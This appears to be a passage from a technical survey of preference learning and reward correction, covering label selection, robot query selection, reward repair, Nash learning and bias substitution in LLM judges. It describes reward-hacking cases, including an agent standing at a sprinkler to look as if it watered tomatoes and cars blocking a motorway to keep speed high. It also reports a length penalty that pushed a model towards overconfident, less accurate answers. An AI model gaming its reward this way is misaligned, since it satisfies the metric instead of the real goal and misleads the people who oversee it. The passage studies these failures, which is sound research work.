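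Debiased DPO avoids unstable weights during training because it compares two fixed datasets. For the same reason, its correction never covers answers that only the new policy would write. The straightforward solution is to collect fresh human labels as the policy changes, but this costs more, so it is important to choose the right pairs to label.

### Choosing what to ask people

A developer can send people the pairs on which the judge seems most likely to be wrong, but this makes the checked pairs unrepresentative. Pham and colleagues' theory can account for this if the developer knows each pair's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. Suppose a program sends people half of the pairs on which the judge is uncertain and 5% of the rest. A checked pair from the uncertain group then stands for 2 pairs, and one from the confident group stands for 20.

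In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) chose questions for a robot that had first learned from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The method sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those that don't matter. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. The robot then asks people to compare the pair of movements that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

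In simulation, this improved the robot's behaviour by 13% over standard question selection after five questions, and by up to 31% in one case. In a study with 12 participants, choosing questions this way helped, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. The robot in the study had the correct list of poorly taught features, which a real system would have to guess. Directing attention has a drawback, because people who judge only one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. In some simulations, performance peaked after a few questions of this kind and then declined.

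A scripted teacher's mistakes come from a formula that somebody wrote, and it may be easier to repair the formula than to learn a reward from nothing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this by adding a learned correction $g$ to the written reward:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

An agent first trains on the written reward. A labeller then compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. The program fits $g$ to these preference labels, using a loss with two additional terms. The first keeps $g$ near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The second applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and favours lowering the loser's reward over raising the winner's. The agent then retrains and the process repeats, with both terms fading so that they don't prevent larger corrections.

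In one test, an agent has to water tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, so the written reward favours going there. The reference policy really waters some of the tomatoes, and comparisons with it show that the reward for standing at the sprinkler is too high. The other tests involve pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and traffic. In the traffic test, the written reward is average speed, and the agent keeps it high by having self-driving cars block a motorway entrance.

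With the numbers of labels tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and did better than the reference policies. But the program generated all the labels from the known true reward. People comparing months of simulated lockdown policy would presumably make different mistakes.

### Replacing the single reward

All these corrections assume a single standard. If the choices follow several orderings, as the evidence on language models and crowds suggests they sometimes do, correcting the labels won't make a single reward fit them. Learning a separate reward for each principle or group brings back the earlier problem of how to weight the rewards.

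Nash learning does not need a reward. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a preference model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. Two policies play a game in which each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing, and people prefer each one's answer half the time.

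Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, 65%, so a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of labels on each pair ranks A first. But a policy that always answered A would lose to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy answers C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

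With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi^*)/\beta}$$

where $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to one drawn from the policy itself. This is the usual solution with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate depends on the policy, so the program has to find the two together.

The method still averages over people. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that an answer some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. For example, an answer that wins 90% of comparisons in one half of the population and 10% in the other averages 50%, the same as an answer that wins half its comparisons in both. Their version penalizes this variation and can treat groups of labellers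 separately. In their experiments, it improved safety without a statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

Neither version corrects a biased judge. If the preference model learns from a judge that favors long answers, the equilibrium policy will write long answers. The developer still needs human labels to find the bias, or has to guess what it is.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

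Developers often suspect that an LLM judge has a bias, such as a preference for length, and correct for it without collecting any human labels. This can make the judge less accurate if people also prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on machine-written summaries whose human quality scores rose strongly with length. The correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. It helped on a different benchmark, where the human labels didn't show the judge's preference for length.

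Even when a bias is real, removing it can redirect the training towards another one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token in an answer. They compared no penalty with two penalty strengths, using four training runs for each:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
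|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and was right less often, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

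A likely explanation is that caveats make answers longer. At the strongest penalty, dropping a 25-token caveat raises the reward by 2 points, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Shorter answers may also give the model fewer tokens in which to work out the facts, which could explain some of the lost accuracy even without a shift towards confidence.

A standard test of the reward model can miss this because it uses a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every test score is the same across the four. Only the starting policy differs, yet the outcomes range from a clean improvement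 to a fall in true reward.

They also reviewed 30 published studies of bias corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this problem. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved, but didn't adequately track whether other biases had grown.

Correcting a judge with human labels is less vulnerable to this because it targets every disagreement in the labelled pairs, not just one suspected cause. But those pairs are also a fixed set, so they can't show what the judge will reward once the policy writes differently. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least briefly on the corrected reward, from at least two different starting policies, and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of each policy's answers. Even this detects changes only in the features the developer has chosen to measure.
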